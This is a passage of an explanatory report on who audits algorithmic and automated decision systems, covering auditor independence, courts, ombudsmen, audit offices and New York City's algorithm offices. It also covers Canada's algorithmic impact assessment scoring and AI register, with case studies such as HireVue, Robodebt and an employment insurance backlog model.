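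Near the end of the experiment, the engineers checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, those auditors had reported that only 7% of readings were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

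Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported fewer passing results under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them were still over the limit.

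The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters already expected serious penalties, so honest audits gave them a reason to clean up.

The experiment tested all parts of the new system together, so its results can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately. They expected the parts to work best together. Without spot checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings, and plants could still look for lenient auditors if auditors were not randomly assigned.

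### Would this work for software?

Duflo and colleagues think all third-party audit markets have this conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not apply in other sectors. Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund would be feasible for software. The assignments might need to be longer, since an auditor can take months to learn a complicated system. The researchers also suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who have to learn a company's books.

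Spot checks are harder to transfer to software audits. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second software auditor can likewise recalculate selection rates from the original records, and could catch a colleague who used only the rows that gave a good result. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether the cost of care is a fair stand-in for illness, and paying them to agree would encourage both to give the conventional answer.

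The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that punished serious violations. New York City's law sets no pass mark, so a more honest auditor there might change what the public knows without changing how employers hire. A regulator could test this by assigning auditors at random to some companies, then comparing those companies' audit reports and later behavior with those of the rest.

### A system for outside auditors

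Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, food safety, medicine and other fields to design a system for auditing algorithms. They argue that if a company chooses and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from the company checking itself. The label "third-party" doesn't guarantee independence, because some writers apply it to hired firms, while Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve it for auditors who have no contract with the company.

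The proposed system begins with a national database where people could report harm from algorithms, much as doctors and patients report side effects of medicines. Regulators could then send auditors to the systems with repeated reports. One study of nursing homes found that complaints predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines about problems such as bad streets, so the body running the database would have to seek out reports from people who rarely complain. Companies and agencies would also have to disclose which algorithms they use, since people can't report a system they don't know about.

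A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditors, or a central fund would pay them. Raji and colleagues also propose an oversight board like the one Congress created after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of public companies. The board could discipline auditors, stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and decide whether they must rotate between clients. The evidence on rotation is mixed. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before, but an auditor who stays with a company gets to know its business better.

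Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. Outside researchers can face legal threats, as a New York University team did when it studied Facebook's advertising. Their proposal would give vetted auditors access suited to the audit's scope, and professional standards would limit their legal liability. A company could keep its model secret by letting auditors test it through a controlled interface, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does with face-recognition software. An auditor who sold the company's information to a competitor could lose accreditation. Journalists, law firms and public-interest groups could qualify as auditors alongside academics, who may prefer new research questions to those that matter most to the people affected.

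The auditor would file each audit report in a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to vetted people who request it. Auditors would also return to check for changes. Repeated audits of Facebook found that it was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after saying it would stop.

Some of these proposals have stronger evidence than others. The case for making auditors financially independent of their clients is strong, but Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from other fields is selective and that some measures may work only in combination. Detailed standards can make audits more consistent, but they can also encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement. Compliance could also be expensive for small vendors. One study put the average cost of complying with American financial reporting rules at $2.2 million for a public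 company.

An independent auditor can also miss a problem because it doesn't test for it. NIST tested face-recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. Gender Shades, a study by independent researchers, exposed such gaps in commercial products, and NIST later found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

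### Who is doing the auditing

Costanza-Chock and colleagues studied how people in AI auditing work and what they want. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations connected with the field, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Sixteen respondents had audited as contractors, 12 inside their own organisations, and 11 as outsiders with no contract.

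The researchers recommend mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation. They also want organisations to tell people when an algorithm is used on them, auditors to consider reports of real harm, and the people most at risk to take part in audits. These recommendations overlap heavily with those in *Outsider Oversight*, but Raji co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two separate teams would be. Only three regulators answered the survey, which could not test whether the recommendations work.

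A commercial market for algorithmic audits has developed. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the "big four" accounting and consulting firms as contractors when developers hire them, and argues that Europe also needs audits by researchers and civil society.

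These firms may influence the standards as well as the audits. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, notes that Deloitte proposed using its own methods for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act because the law did not specify any. Experienced auditors are an obvious source of methods, but a firm that both writes the criteria and sells the audits has a reason to prefer criteria its clients can meet. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led standards lack credibility and that dedicated boards should oversee them.

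### Audits that make a bad system look good

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warn about "audit washing," in which a company uses a weak audit to gain credit for a system that doesn't deserve it. This can leave the public worse off than having no audit would, because customers and regulators may stop asking questions.

A company can also misuse a favourable result by applying it to a different problem. The face-recognition company Clearview AI claimed 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the claim was true, it did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected people's photographs.

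The AI Now Institute argues that even good audits can distract from more basic reforms. For example, police facial recognition software could pass a bias audit by recognising every face in a crowd with equal accuracy, but people could still object to the police scanning crowds at all. AI Now also objects that audits leave researchers and affected communities, who have little money, to find the harm caused by wealthy companies. It prefers clear legal limits on what companies may do, and thinks the industry supports audits partly because they are less burdensome than such limits.

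Supporters of audits can reply that outside investigations have often given campaigners the evidence they needed to demand such limits, a point AI Now accepts. They can also make audits harder to misuse by publishing the criteria in advance. Raji and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of housing law rather than whether it is biased. AI Now speaks more favourably of regulators' inspections with narrow questions like this, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago.

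A regulator also needs the power to stop a system that fails, and the company must be required to fix faults by a deadline. The American board that oversees financial auditors encourages repairs by not publishing some of the defects it finds in an audit firm's work if the firm corrects them within 12 months. A similar rule for algorithms would have to ensure that people already harmed still learn what happened.

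These measures deal with weak audits better than with AI Now's deeper objection. A legislature can't let an auditor decide whether police should scan crowds. It should decide that first, and require audits only for uses it is prepared to allow.

### Six questions to ask about an auditor

The table gives a short test for any audit and applies it to HireVue's.

| Question | A reassuring answer | HireVue's audit |
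|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | A regulator, an accreditation body, or the auditor on its own initiative | HireVue |
| Who pays? | A central fund or another source the audited body doesn't control | HireVue |
| Who sets the questions? | A published standard, with room for the auditor to add questions | HireVue controlled the scope |
| Who grants access? | The law, with a right to see the system, its data and relevant records | HireVue, without independent tests of its data or models |
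| Who publishes? | The auditor or a public register, without the audited body's approval | HireVue, to readers who signed a confidentiality agreement |
| What follows? | A deadline for repairs, and a regulator that can stop the system | The audit was voluntary, so HireVue could decide |

Few auditors do well on every question. The ProPublica journalists who investigated COMPAS chose their own subject and questions and published what they found, but they had no right to inspect the software and no power to make courts stop using it. A government inspector may have both powers but need a minister's permission to publish.

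## Which public bodies can check a government's algorithms?

When a government uses the software, most of the people with legal power to inspect it also work for the government. Four kinds of public body have this power: courts, ombudsmen, audit offices (which check how governments spend money and run programmes) and, more recently, offices created to supervise algorithms. Their powers vary by place, but the table shows the usual pattern.

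| Body | What it can compel | When it acts | Expertise | Can it order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Evidence relevant to the case | After someone sues | Law, plus any technical experts the parties can afford | Yes |
| Ombudsman | An agency's records and answers | After complaints, or on its own initiative | Law and administration | Usually not |
| Audit office | An agency's records, data and answers | When it chooses | Auditing, sometimes with data specialists | Usually not |
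| Algorithm office | Whatever its founding law allows | Before an agency uses a system, and after complaints | Software, if it can hire the staff | Depends on its founding law |

### Stopping a system in court

Michigan used software to cut off food assistance for anyone with an outstanding felony warrant. *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (Bunnell, 2021) reports that the software wrongly disqualified more than 19,000 people, without proper notice or a chance to object. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals court held that people could sue to enforce their right to these benefits, and that the state had to offer notice and a fair hearing before refusing or ending them. The state had to comply with this ruling, whereas it might have been free to disregard an ombudsman's advice.

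A court can stop a system without learning how it works. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, which combined government records to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, the court found that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life because it had too few safeguards, and cited a serious lack of transparency. The judges had too little information to establish whether SyRI's risk scores were any good, but they could rule against it without knowing this.

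Courts have to wait for someone to sue, which can take years. Robodebt had run for about four years before the government conceded Deanna Amato's case.

### When an agency can ignore the advice

An ombudsman can investigate without a lawsuit and look at how a whole agency works. The Commonwealth Ombudsman made seven recommendations in its report on Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The recommendations included annual training in administrative law and an active search for errors in automated systems. The employment department accepted all seven and promised not to resume automated cancellations until its systems complied with the law.

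The department had paused the cancellations almost five months before it told the Ombudsman about them, so the investigation explained the failure but did not stop it. The Ombudsman's strength was in reconstructing how officials had misunderstood the law, while a separate review by the consultancy Deloitte found that the computer system itself had become "increasingly unstable".

Agencies also accept advice more readily when it doesn't conflict with a policy they want to keep. In the aged care case, the health department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation to restore overrides. According to UA.News, the Ombudsman also found that the department had not carried out the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency. Testing the algorithm itself would have required clinicians as well as lawyers.

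### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit is the national auditor, not a court of law. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing algorithms, with criteria for governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and the security of the computer systems. Ethical questions are part of each. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the framework to systems at nine public bodies. Three of the algorithms met all the basic requirements. Problems with the other six included poor control over how they performed, possible bias, and weak protection against data leaks and unauthorised access.

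This audit could begin without a complaint, and the auditors used the same criteria for every agency. But they didn't choose the nine systems at random, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. A pass also doesn't show that an agency chose the right target.

In 2024 the Court of Audit followed this with a wider survey, *Focus on AI in Central Government*, in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. The survey relied on their own answers, so it covered far more systems than the audit but examined each one much less closely. In both cases, the auditors could report to parliament but could not order an agency to switch off a system.

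### New York's task force

In 2017 New York City's council became the first legislative body in the United States to pass a law on the transparency of government algorithms. The law created a task force, which began in 2018 and had to make recommendations on six topics, including how people could get an explanation of a decision and what the city should do for anyone harmed by a biased system. Bunnell concludes that the task force dealt with only one of the six, the criteria for choosing which systems to regulate.

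Bunnell attributes this mainly to powers the council dropped from the bill. The first draft would have made the source code of every city system public. Vendors objected that this would expose their trade secrets, and some policy experts feared it would create security risks and help people cheat the benefits system. A later draft would have required agencies to report on their systems, but the mayor's administration rejected it. The task force therefore depended on what agencies volunteered and never obtained a list of the systems the city used. Its members could not agree on whether they were legally allowed to examine the city's actual systems. They eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. In November 2019 they published a report with only general recommendations.

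The mayor also appointed the members and chose officials from the mayor's office as chair and co-chair. Some members said city employees had written most of the report and stifled dissent.

More independence would not have fixed the law's broad definition, which covered any computerised algorithm that helped someone make a decision. That could include many routine office tools, and the task force struggled to separate those from systems worth examining. Bunnell recommends that legislatures settle the definition themselves to avoid this kind of argument. But New York's later law on hiring software used a definition so narrow that employers could decide they were exempt.

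### An officer, a list and six posts

The task force's most useful recommendation was to create a central body to guide agencies' use of algorithms, though its members disagreed about whether that body should have enforcement powers. Mayor Bill de Blasio responded by creating a single post, an algorithms management and policy officer. The officer reported to the official who had chaired the task force.

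Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* reports that in 2022 Mayor Eric Adams's administration cut the post and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation. The council later required agencies to report every year which automated decision systems they had used. In 2023 Adams published an AI plan with 37 goals. The technology office eventually said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but did not make clear how many it had finished.

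On 25 November 2025 the council tried again with three bills, together called the GUARD Act. The main bill, which passed by 48 votes to none, created an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to intro.nyc's *Establishing an office of algorithmic accountability* (2024), the office must assess a tool's risks before an agency uses it, receive complaints from the public, take "corrective action" and report its assessments to the council and the mayor. The New York City Council announced that the other two bills require the office to set basic standards for AI that affects the public and to publish a list of the systems it has assessed.

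These powers are much stronger than the task force's, particularly if "corrective action" includes stopping a tool that an agency wants to keep. But Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the council that the bills lacked specific criteria for audits. The office will have to write its own criteria, and the tests of DNA software showed how easily an organisation can meet a vague standard without achieving the standard's purpose.

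The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that City Hall, under new mayor Zohran Mamdani, had budgeted for six positions and said the work was moving ahead. By early September, City Hall had announced nothing more. The six employees would have to review tools from every city agency, including the police and the schools. By comparison, the city's consumer protection department announced a research division of 36.

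### What the State Comptroller found

The most detailed public account of the city's progress came from an older institution, the office of the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, which audits public agencies and doesn't answer to the mayor. In 2023 it examined how the city governed its use of AI, using a sample of agencies that included the police and children's services. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" and made three recommendations.

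In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, his auditors found that the city had only partly carried out all three. It had written definitions of AI and early guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun developing a process for assessing risks. But it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Smart Cities Dive adds that the technology office had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias.

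Much of the city's system was voluntary. Agencies decided what to report, and some risk assessments took place only if an agency wanted one. Officials still disagreed about what counted as AI, much as the task force had struggled with its own definition. The city pointed out that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. Agencies may have become more honest or bought more software, and nobody can tell which without inspecting them.

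The Comptroller's office kept checking while the task force dissolved and the officer's post disappeared, but in three years it could not get the city to carry out three recommendations in full. It had similar trouble with the state government. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) recounts that DiNapoli called an audit of four state agencies in April 2025 "a wake-up call" about weak AI guidance. A year later, the governor announced that the state would extend an AI assistant from 1,200 employees to more than 100,000. The assistant mainly drafts and summarises documents, so it poses different risks from software that decides benefit claims, but the audit evidently didn't slow its introduction.

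### Can an office inside the executive be independent?

Bunnell argues that a mayor's office has an obvious interest in leaving its own agencies alone. New York's record supports this, since one mayor's administration controlled the task force and the next eliminated the officer's position. The new office will probably be harder to abolish because a law requires it, but a mayor who dislikes it could still leave posts empty or delay its work.

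An internal office, though, can examine a system before the city signs the contract, whereas courts and auditors usually get involved years later. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, said the new office's success would depend partly on whether City Hall made it part of the approval process and whether its reviews were fast enough for agencies. An office with a role in approvals could have asked why a vendor's contract allowed only five support calls.

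An internal office is well suited to catching mistakes that the government doesn't want to make, but much less likely to stop something the government does want. According to Moynihan in *Robodebt*, the Australian government expected the Robodebt scheme to save A$4.77 billion. It went ahead despite warnings from its own lawyers, and ministers and senior officials would have had good reason to overrule a small internal office that opposed the scheme too.

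### Bunnell's independent commission

Bunnell proposes that states and cities create an Algorithmic Transparency Commission outside the control of the executive, the agencies and their vendors. It would make binding rules for public agencies, audit their systems, subpoena documents, hold hearings and bring enforcement proceedings. People could also sue an agency that broke the commission's minimum rules on disclosure or fairness.

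The commission would sort systems by risk, considering how complex they are, how much people oversee them, how many people they affect and how seriously. For the riskiest systems, it might require an agency to publish the source code and training data before using them. For most others, the agency would publish the system's purpose, data sources and the weight it gives each factor, and only the commission and its auditors would see the code. This lighter rule would still have required Rosa's agency to reveal its weights.

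Bunnell prefers a commission to detailed legislation because a commission can revise its rules as technology changes. A bill in Washington State would have required vendors to make every system and its data freely available for independent testing. Bunnell doubts that this makes sense for low-risk software, and warns that vendors may raise their prices or refuse to sell. New York is a big enough customer to insist on access, but a small town may not be.

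The weak point is the commission's independence. Bunnell models the commission on state ethics commissions, mainly New York's Joint Commission on Public Ethics, which supervised more than 250,000 state officers and employees. New York replaced that body in 2022, after years of criticism that it was too close to the politicians who appointed its members. Bunnell concedes that appointments may matter more than structure, and that such a commission is deliberately unaccountable to the public.

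Independence has become even harder to secure in the federal government. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo sees the decision as part of an effort to clarify who is responsible for what the government does (*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). The decision doesn't directly prevent a state or city from creating Bunnell's commission, but the heads of a federal commission with power over agencies could no longer count on protection from dismissal. Congress could give the job to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, but under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) it can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. A federal body therefore probably can't be both independent of the president and able to give orders.

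### Making judges' trust depend on an audit

Courts already have independence and the power to give orders, but they lack the time and technical knowledge to examine many systems. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 that they classed as "high-impact". American judges have traditionally dealt with technical questions by deferring to an agency's expertise, which means accepting its judgement if it seems reasonable. (In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a related practice, deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.)

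Caputo proposes "deference to audit" for decisions that rely on AI. A judge would defer to an agency if it had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than because of the agency's expertise. The agency would also have to keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and go through a new public procedure when it changed a model so much that it was effectively changing the rule.

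Agencies now lack a reason to audit their algorithms, and the proposal would give them one. Arkansas officials could not explain their home-care algorithm, so a judge would have had little reason to trust them. The proposal would also spread the cost of examining a program, because many cases could rely on the same audit.

The value of an audit depends largely on who writes the standards and who carries it out. If agencies audit themselves against vague criteria, judges may defer to audits that are only paperwork. Claimants challenging an audited system might then be worse off than before, because the judge would have a new reason not to look further. Courts could prevent this by giving full deference only when the auditor was independent, and by letting claimants challenge what the audit left out.

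Caputo's rule about changed models would also miss failures like Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, so an agency would need to repeat its audit whenever the relevant law changed.

### Australia's unfinished framework

In 2023, Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider establishing a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine both the technical side of systems and their fairness. The commission also called for a consistent legal framework, with clear routes to review and plain-language explanations, as IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* notes.

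In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Attorney-General's Department was already developing a framework in January, according to iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use*, and a public consultation had closed a year before that. In July the government had still not decided, among other things, which systems the rules would cover, whether they would apply to contractors, how people could appeal and which body would enforce them, according to *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

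In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would give the existing Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit functions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would also require risk assessments, explanations and, for high-risk systems, a human override. In November the Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, called instead for mandatory audits and an independent oversight body with powers to inspect and investigate. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the government had still not given a date for a draft of its own framework.

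Meanwhile, the government has proposed automating more decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Its bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. If parliament passes it before the framework exists, whoever supervises these systems will have to fix them after people already depend on them.

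### One specialist body or many regulators?

Bunnell argues for a single body partly by borrowing an argument Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren made for a federal consumer finance agency. When several regulators share responsibility, each can leave a problem to the others. A central body also makes better use of scarce experts, who can apply what they learn from a benefits system to one that screens visa applications. Without a central body, enforcement can fall to an agency that lacks the relevant expertise. New York's consumer protection department, for example, enforced the hiring law without expertise in AI or discrimination.

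The argument for existing regulators is that the hardest questions are often about the subject rather than the software. Judging whether spending is a fair measure of illness, for example, takes medical knowledge. Existing bodies also have powers they can use without waiting for a new law. Australia's information commissioner used freedom-of-information law to review 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, and found that only four disclosed that they did so. The review relied mostly on the agencies' websites and published documents, and it could not show whether any of the systems worked.

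New York's experience favours strengthening existing bodies first. The city created a series of specialist bodies and posts between 2018 and 2026, but the State Comptroller still produced much of the most useful evidence. A government could set up a shared team of engineers and statisticians for its ombudsman, auditor and sector regulators, and require agencies to give the team access to their systems. But regulators don't always ask for help. New York's consumer department, for example, didn't consult the city's technology office.

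Even with a shared team, ombudsmen and auditors usually couldn't order changes. Legislatures could require an agency to suspend a high-risk system within a fixed time after a serious adverse finding, unless it fixed the fault or persuaded a court that the finding was wrong. An agency that wanted to keep using the system unchanged would then have to go to court, and people like Deanna Amato would no longer have to sue to stop it.

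## Do impact assessments and public registers restrain designers?

Courts, ombudsmen and auditors usually examine a system after people have come to depend on it, when changing it is expensive. If Rosa's heating agency had realised before January that three months of income could mislead, it could have changed one question on a form. By March it would have had to reopen thousands of decisions. In an impact assessment, an agency considers such problems before it uses a system, and writes down the system's purpose, risks and safeguards. If it publishes the assessment in time, other people can object while changes are still cheap. Some governments also keep a public register of the systems they use, with a short description of each.

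### From dams to algorithms

Impact assessments come from environmental law. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the likely effects of major projects, such as dams and highways, and to compare alternatives before going ahead. The public can comment on a draft, and opponents can ask a court to halt the project if the study is inadequate. But the Supreme Court said in 1989 that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the agency doesn't have to choose the least harmful option.

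In 2018 the AI Now Institute proposed something similar for algorithms. A public agency would list the systems it used or planned to buy and assess how each might affect people. Outside researchers would get access to the systems, and the public could comment and challenge poor assessments. AI Now therefore didn't expect the agency's own account to be enough. A year later, Canada's federal government adopted the self-assessment but much less of the outside scrutiny.

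### How Canada scores a system

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to fill in a questionnaire and publish the results before it starts using an automated decision system. The directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration.

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the safeguard points, its risk score drops by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level, which determines what the department has to do. The table shows the main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025.

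| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Must a person make the final decision? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
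| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Suppose a system gets 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department gets 62 safeguard points, it can reduce the risk score to 76.5, or 45%. The system then drops to Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the department awards itself the safeguard points.

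The questionnaire is a scoring system, and its weights involve policy choices, as the weights in Rosa's score did. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about effects on people and the environment. A system that got all 52 points for its effects and none in other areas would score 31%, which counts as "moderate impact". Real systems also get points in other areas, but a department can still get a fairly low score for a system that could do serious harm.

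The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that never investigated a risk can therefore receive a lower level than one that investigated and found it.

### Who checks the answers

The department's own officials fill in the questionnaire. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and departments must be ready to show documents that support their answers. For systems at Level II or above, the department must also consult outside experts or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows the experts to come from other public bodies, universities, civil society and private vendors. The Government of Canada (2025) tells departments to contact and select the reviewers themselves.

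Reviewers can check the impact assessment questionnaire as well as the software. Data scientists from Canada's foreign ministry examined a system that speeds up decisions on some work permits, and their task included validating its impact assessment, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. But a Level I system needs no review, so a department that underestimates the risks may avoid the review that would reveal its mistake.

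Canada's directive sets no fixed penalty for departments that break its rules. The Treasury Board can take any measure it thinks appropriate, as long as the Financial Administration Act allows it. Because the directive is an internal government policy rather than a statute, people affected by a system can't enforce it as directly as opponents of an American dam can enforce environmental law.

When a department uses proprietary software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it, access that many public buyers lack.

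### How one system scored 30 points

Employment and Social Development Canada runs employment insurance, which supports people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. The department has received about 300,000 of these cases each year since 2013, but the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change and have officers work on the rest.

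Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave the model 30 risk points. The department appears to have used an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points, so the score was 24% and the model was in Level I. Questions about data produced 18 of the 30 points. Another five points came from five questions about rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment. Officials answered "little to no impact" to each, which still adds one point. They also answered that claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high.

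Three more points would have put the model in Level II. Officials had answered "no" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another employment insurance backlog project, officials answered "yes" to the same question, which added three points. If the answer was worth the same in both assessments, a "yes" would have required the department to notify the public and have an expert review the model.

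The department reported that the model identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. This could mean that 90% of the claims it labels "no change" really need none. If so, 10,000 of every 100,000 claims the department closed should have changed, and some of the claimants would be owed money. But it could also mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, in which case we can't tell from the figure how many claims are wrongly closed. The department acknowledged that the worst outcome would be to close the claim of someone entitled to more, but did not estimate how often this would happen.

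As safeguards, the department planned to have staff check a random sample of the closed claims and to have an officer do the recalculation if a claimant asked about their file. But Level I does not require the department to tell claimants that a model closed their case, and claimants who don't know this have little reason to ask.

Some of the answers suggest that officials treated the form as paperwork. They answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including the one on why the model would have little effect on people's rights. They also wrote that there were "no trade-offs" between claimants' interests and the programme's goals, although closing claims without recalculating them saves staff time but risks underpaying claimants.

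Even so, publication made this criticism possible. Anyone can read the answers, recalculate the score and ask what the 90% means.

In June 2025 the Canadian government made the questionnaire more detailed and strengthened senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. More detailed questions make it harder for a department to answer vaguely, but the department still writes its own answers.

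### Canada's list of 409 systems

In November 2025 Canada published its first government-wide AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, which belong to 42 organisations. The federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies, and readers can't tell from the register whether the others have no AI or didn't report any.

The researchers counted facts such as who built and who uses each system, then coded the descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms. The framework covers the technology, the organisation around it (including staff training and the law) and the discretion officials keep. One researcher coded the entries first, then the team discussed and revised the codes. They did not calculate how often separate coders would agree, so their counts of who uses and builds the systems are more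 reliable than their judgements about tone.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many translate, search or summarise documents. According to the entries, only 21% use personal information, but another 24% don't specify their data. Departments usually described what a system can do and how much time it should save, but rarely explained how staff learn to use it or what staff should do when they doubt a result.

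Departments were most open about uncertainty when a system was still a pilot. For systems already in use, they often stressed accuracy and reliability, or didn't mention errors. Das and colleagues cite the entry for a program that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers, which suggests near-instant reliability but doesn't discuss poor-quality images or new kinds of fraud.

The gaps matter most when a system can affect someone's rights. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool helps flag high-risk travellers and uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller who reads it can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically triggers an inspection. The fields that Das and colleagues list cover the system's users, developer, data and expected results, but not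 the people it affects or how they can object.

Das and colleagues studied only the register entries, so officers may have good training that the entries don't mention. A translation tool also doesn't need a long account of its effects on the public. But readers need to be able to tell such a tool from a system that does need one, and the register makes this difficult.

The register's scope is also a problem. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. Das and colleagues found no entry under that name, though the tool may be listed under another. The department has maintained that Chinook does not use AI. If that is why it's missing, a register of "AI" leaves out software that affects people's applications, whereas the directive covers any technology that assists or replaces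 an official's judgement. New York City officials have had similar disagreements about what counts.

### Australia's unpublished rules

Australian agencies have a legal duty to publish the rules and guidelines they use to make decisions about the public. Yet when the Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four (17%) disclosed that they did so, and none had published guidelines on it. Some of the other 19 may never have used that authority, but the public can't tell which. New York's hiring audits have the same problem.

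A duty to publish therefore isn't enough if nobody regularly checks compliance. A simple improvement would be to require every agency with this authority to publish a statement, even if it doesn't automate any decisions, so that anyone could see that an agency without a statement was in breach.

### Vendors' accounts of their own products

Agencies can only publish what they know, and much of that comes from vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about their product. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine vendors and ten public employees.

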